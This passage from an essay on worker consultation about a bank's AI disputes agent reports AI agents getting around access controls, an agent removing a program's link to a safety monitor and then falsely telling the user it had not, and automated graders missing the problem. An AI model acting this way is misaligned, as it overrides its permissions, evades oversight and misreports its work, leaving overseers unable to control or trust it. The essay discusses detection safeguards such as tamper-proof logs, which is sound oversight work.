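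Judges and tribunals may also lack technical knowledge. Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher, in *Our AI bosses must respect human laws and dignity*, propose a specialist AI panel within the Fair Work Commission to set standards and resolve disputes. Such a panel could tell whether a bank's figures on wrong refusals were plausible, but it would not help employees who have no right to bring those refusals to the Commission.

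### What staff could have noticed in the OpenAI incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, including some in which they got around access controls. Several occurred while the company was training or testing models, so they are only a rough guide to what might happen in a bank. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

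Employees reading the right records could have noticed some of this behaviour. In one case, the agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical before it went ahead. But no team can read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies rely on automated checks. In this case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the problem.

The bank's disputes staff would be no better placed to notice if the agent began reading accounts that had nothing to do with a dispute. They learn of wrong refusals because customers ring to complain, but no customer would know about this. The bank's security engineers would be more likely to find out, so representatives should include them when collecting reports from staff.

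Asking the agent what it did also isn't a reliable check. In October, an OpenAI agent removed a program's connection to a safety monitor while moving the program to a new system, then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The user could have discovered this only by inspecting the program. An employer should therefore keep a log that the agent cannot change, and alert a person if the log stops. Representatives can reasonably ask for both before launch.

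In at least one case, employees did know. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI staff said they had known about an incident for weeks, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had made it public. Consultation would not have prevented the delay, because it requires an employer to talk to its workers, not to the people its agents have harmed. A works council member who learned of such an incident in a confidential briefing might even have to keep it secret. OpenAI has since begun introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Managers may learn of problems sooner as a result, but they still decide when to tell outsiders.

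### Whether representatives would protect customers

The main objection to relying on workers is that their interests differ from the public's. Suppose that in the talks over the 60 jobs, the union asks for better redundancy pay and for a person to review every refusal. The bank offers eight more weeks' pay if the union drops the review. Many members would accept, and the customers who would be worse off have no vote. A German works council could similarly consent to the override logs in exchange for a job guarantee. The consultation rules don't prevent such bargains, and representatives who put customers first might lose the next election.

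The Commonwealth Bank dispute gives the objection some support, because 45 people kept their jobs and the bank announced no change to the voice bot. It does not prove that anyone traded safety for jobs, since nobody had shown that the bot treated callers badly. There seems to be no public case yet of representatives knowingly making such a trade over an AI agent.

Employees' interests can differ from the public's even without a bargain. Pope expected the Commission's contact centre staff to resist an agent, but they said that sorting calls was the last thing they wanted to do. A caller who struggles to explain a complicated dismissal to a machine might still want a person to answer. Employees may also exaggerate an agent's errors to save their jobs, or oppose logs that would reveal their own mistakes.

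The best reply is that without consultation the bank decides alone, and its interests are further from the customers' than the union's are. The bank saves $300 whenever a $300 claim is wrongly refused and the customer doesn't pursue it. Disputes staff gain nothing from the refusal and have to take the angry call. Even a union that cares only about jobs has a reason to look for the agent's mistakes, and the bank can check the cases the union presents. A bargain between the bank and the union also cannot cancel a customer's legal claim to a refund. If the union gives up the review of refusals, customers are usually no worse off than if the bank had never consulted anyone.

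Customers would be worse off if the bargain allowed the bank to destroy evidence. A works council might, for example, persuade the bank to delete the override logs after 30 days. A customer who challenged a refusal six weeks later would then have no record of similar errors to cite. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the bank to keep anonymous error records for a fixed period, whatever the two sides agree. They could also protect the authority to pause the agent, so that a union could not trade it away to an employer.

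The reply is also weaker for errors that cause staff no trouble. Some customers will accept a wrong refusal and never call, perhaps because the amount is small or they assume the bank must be right. Neither the disputes team nor its union would hear about these errors. To find them, the bank would have to have employees decide a random sample of refused claims again each week, perhaps 50, without seeing the agent's answer. Employees could propose this check, but a financial regulator would have a stronger reason to demand it.
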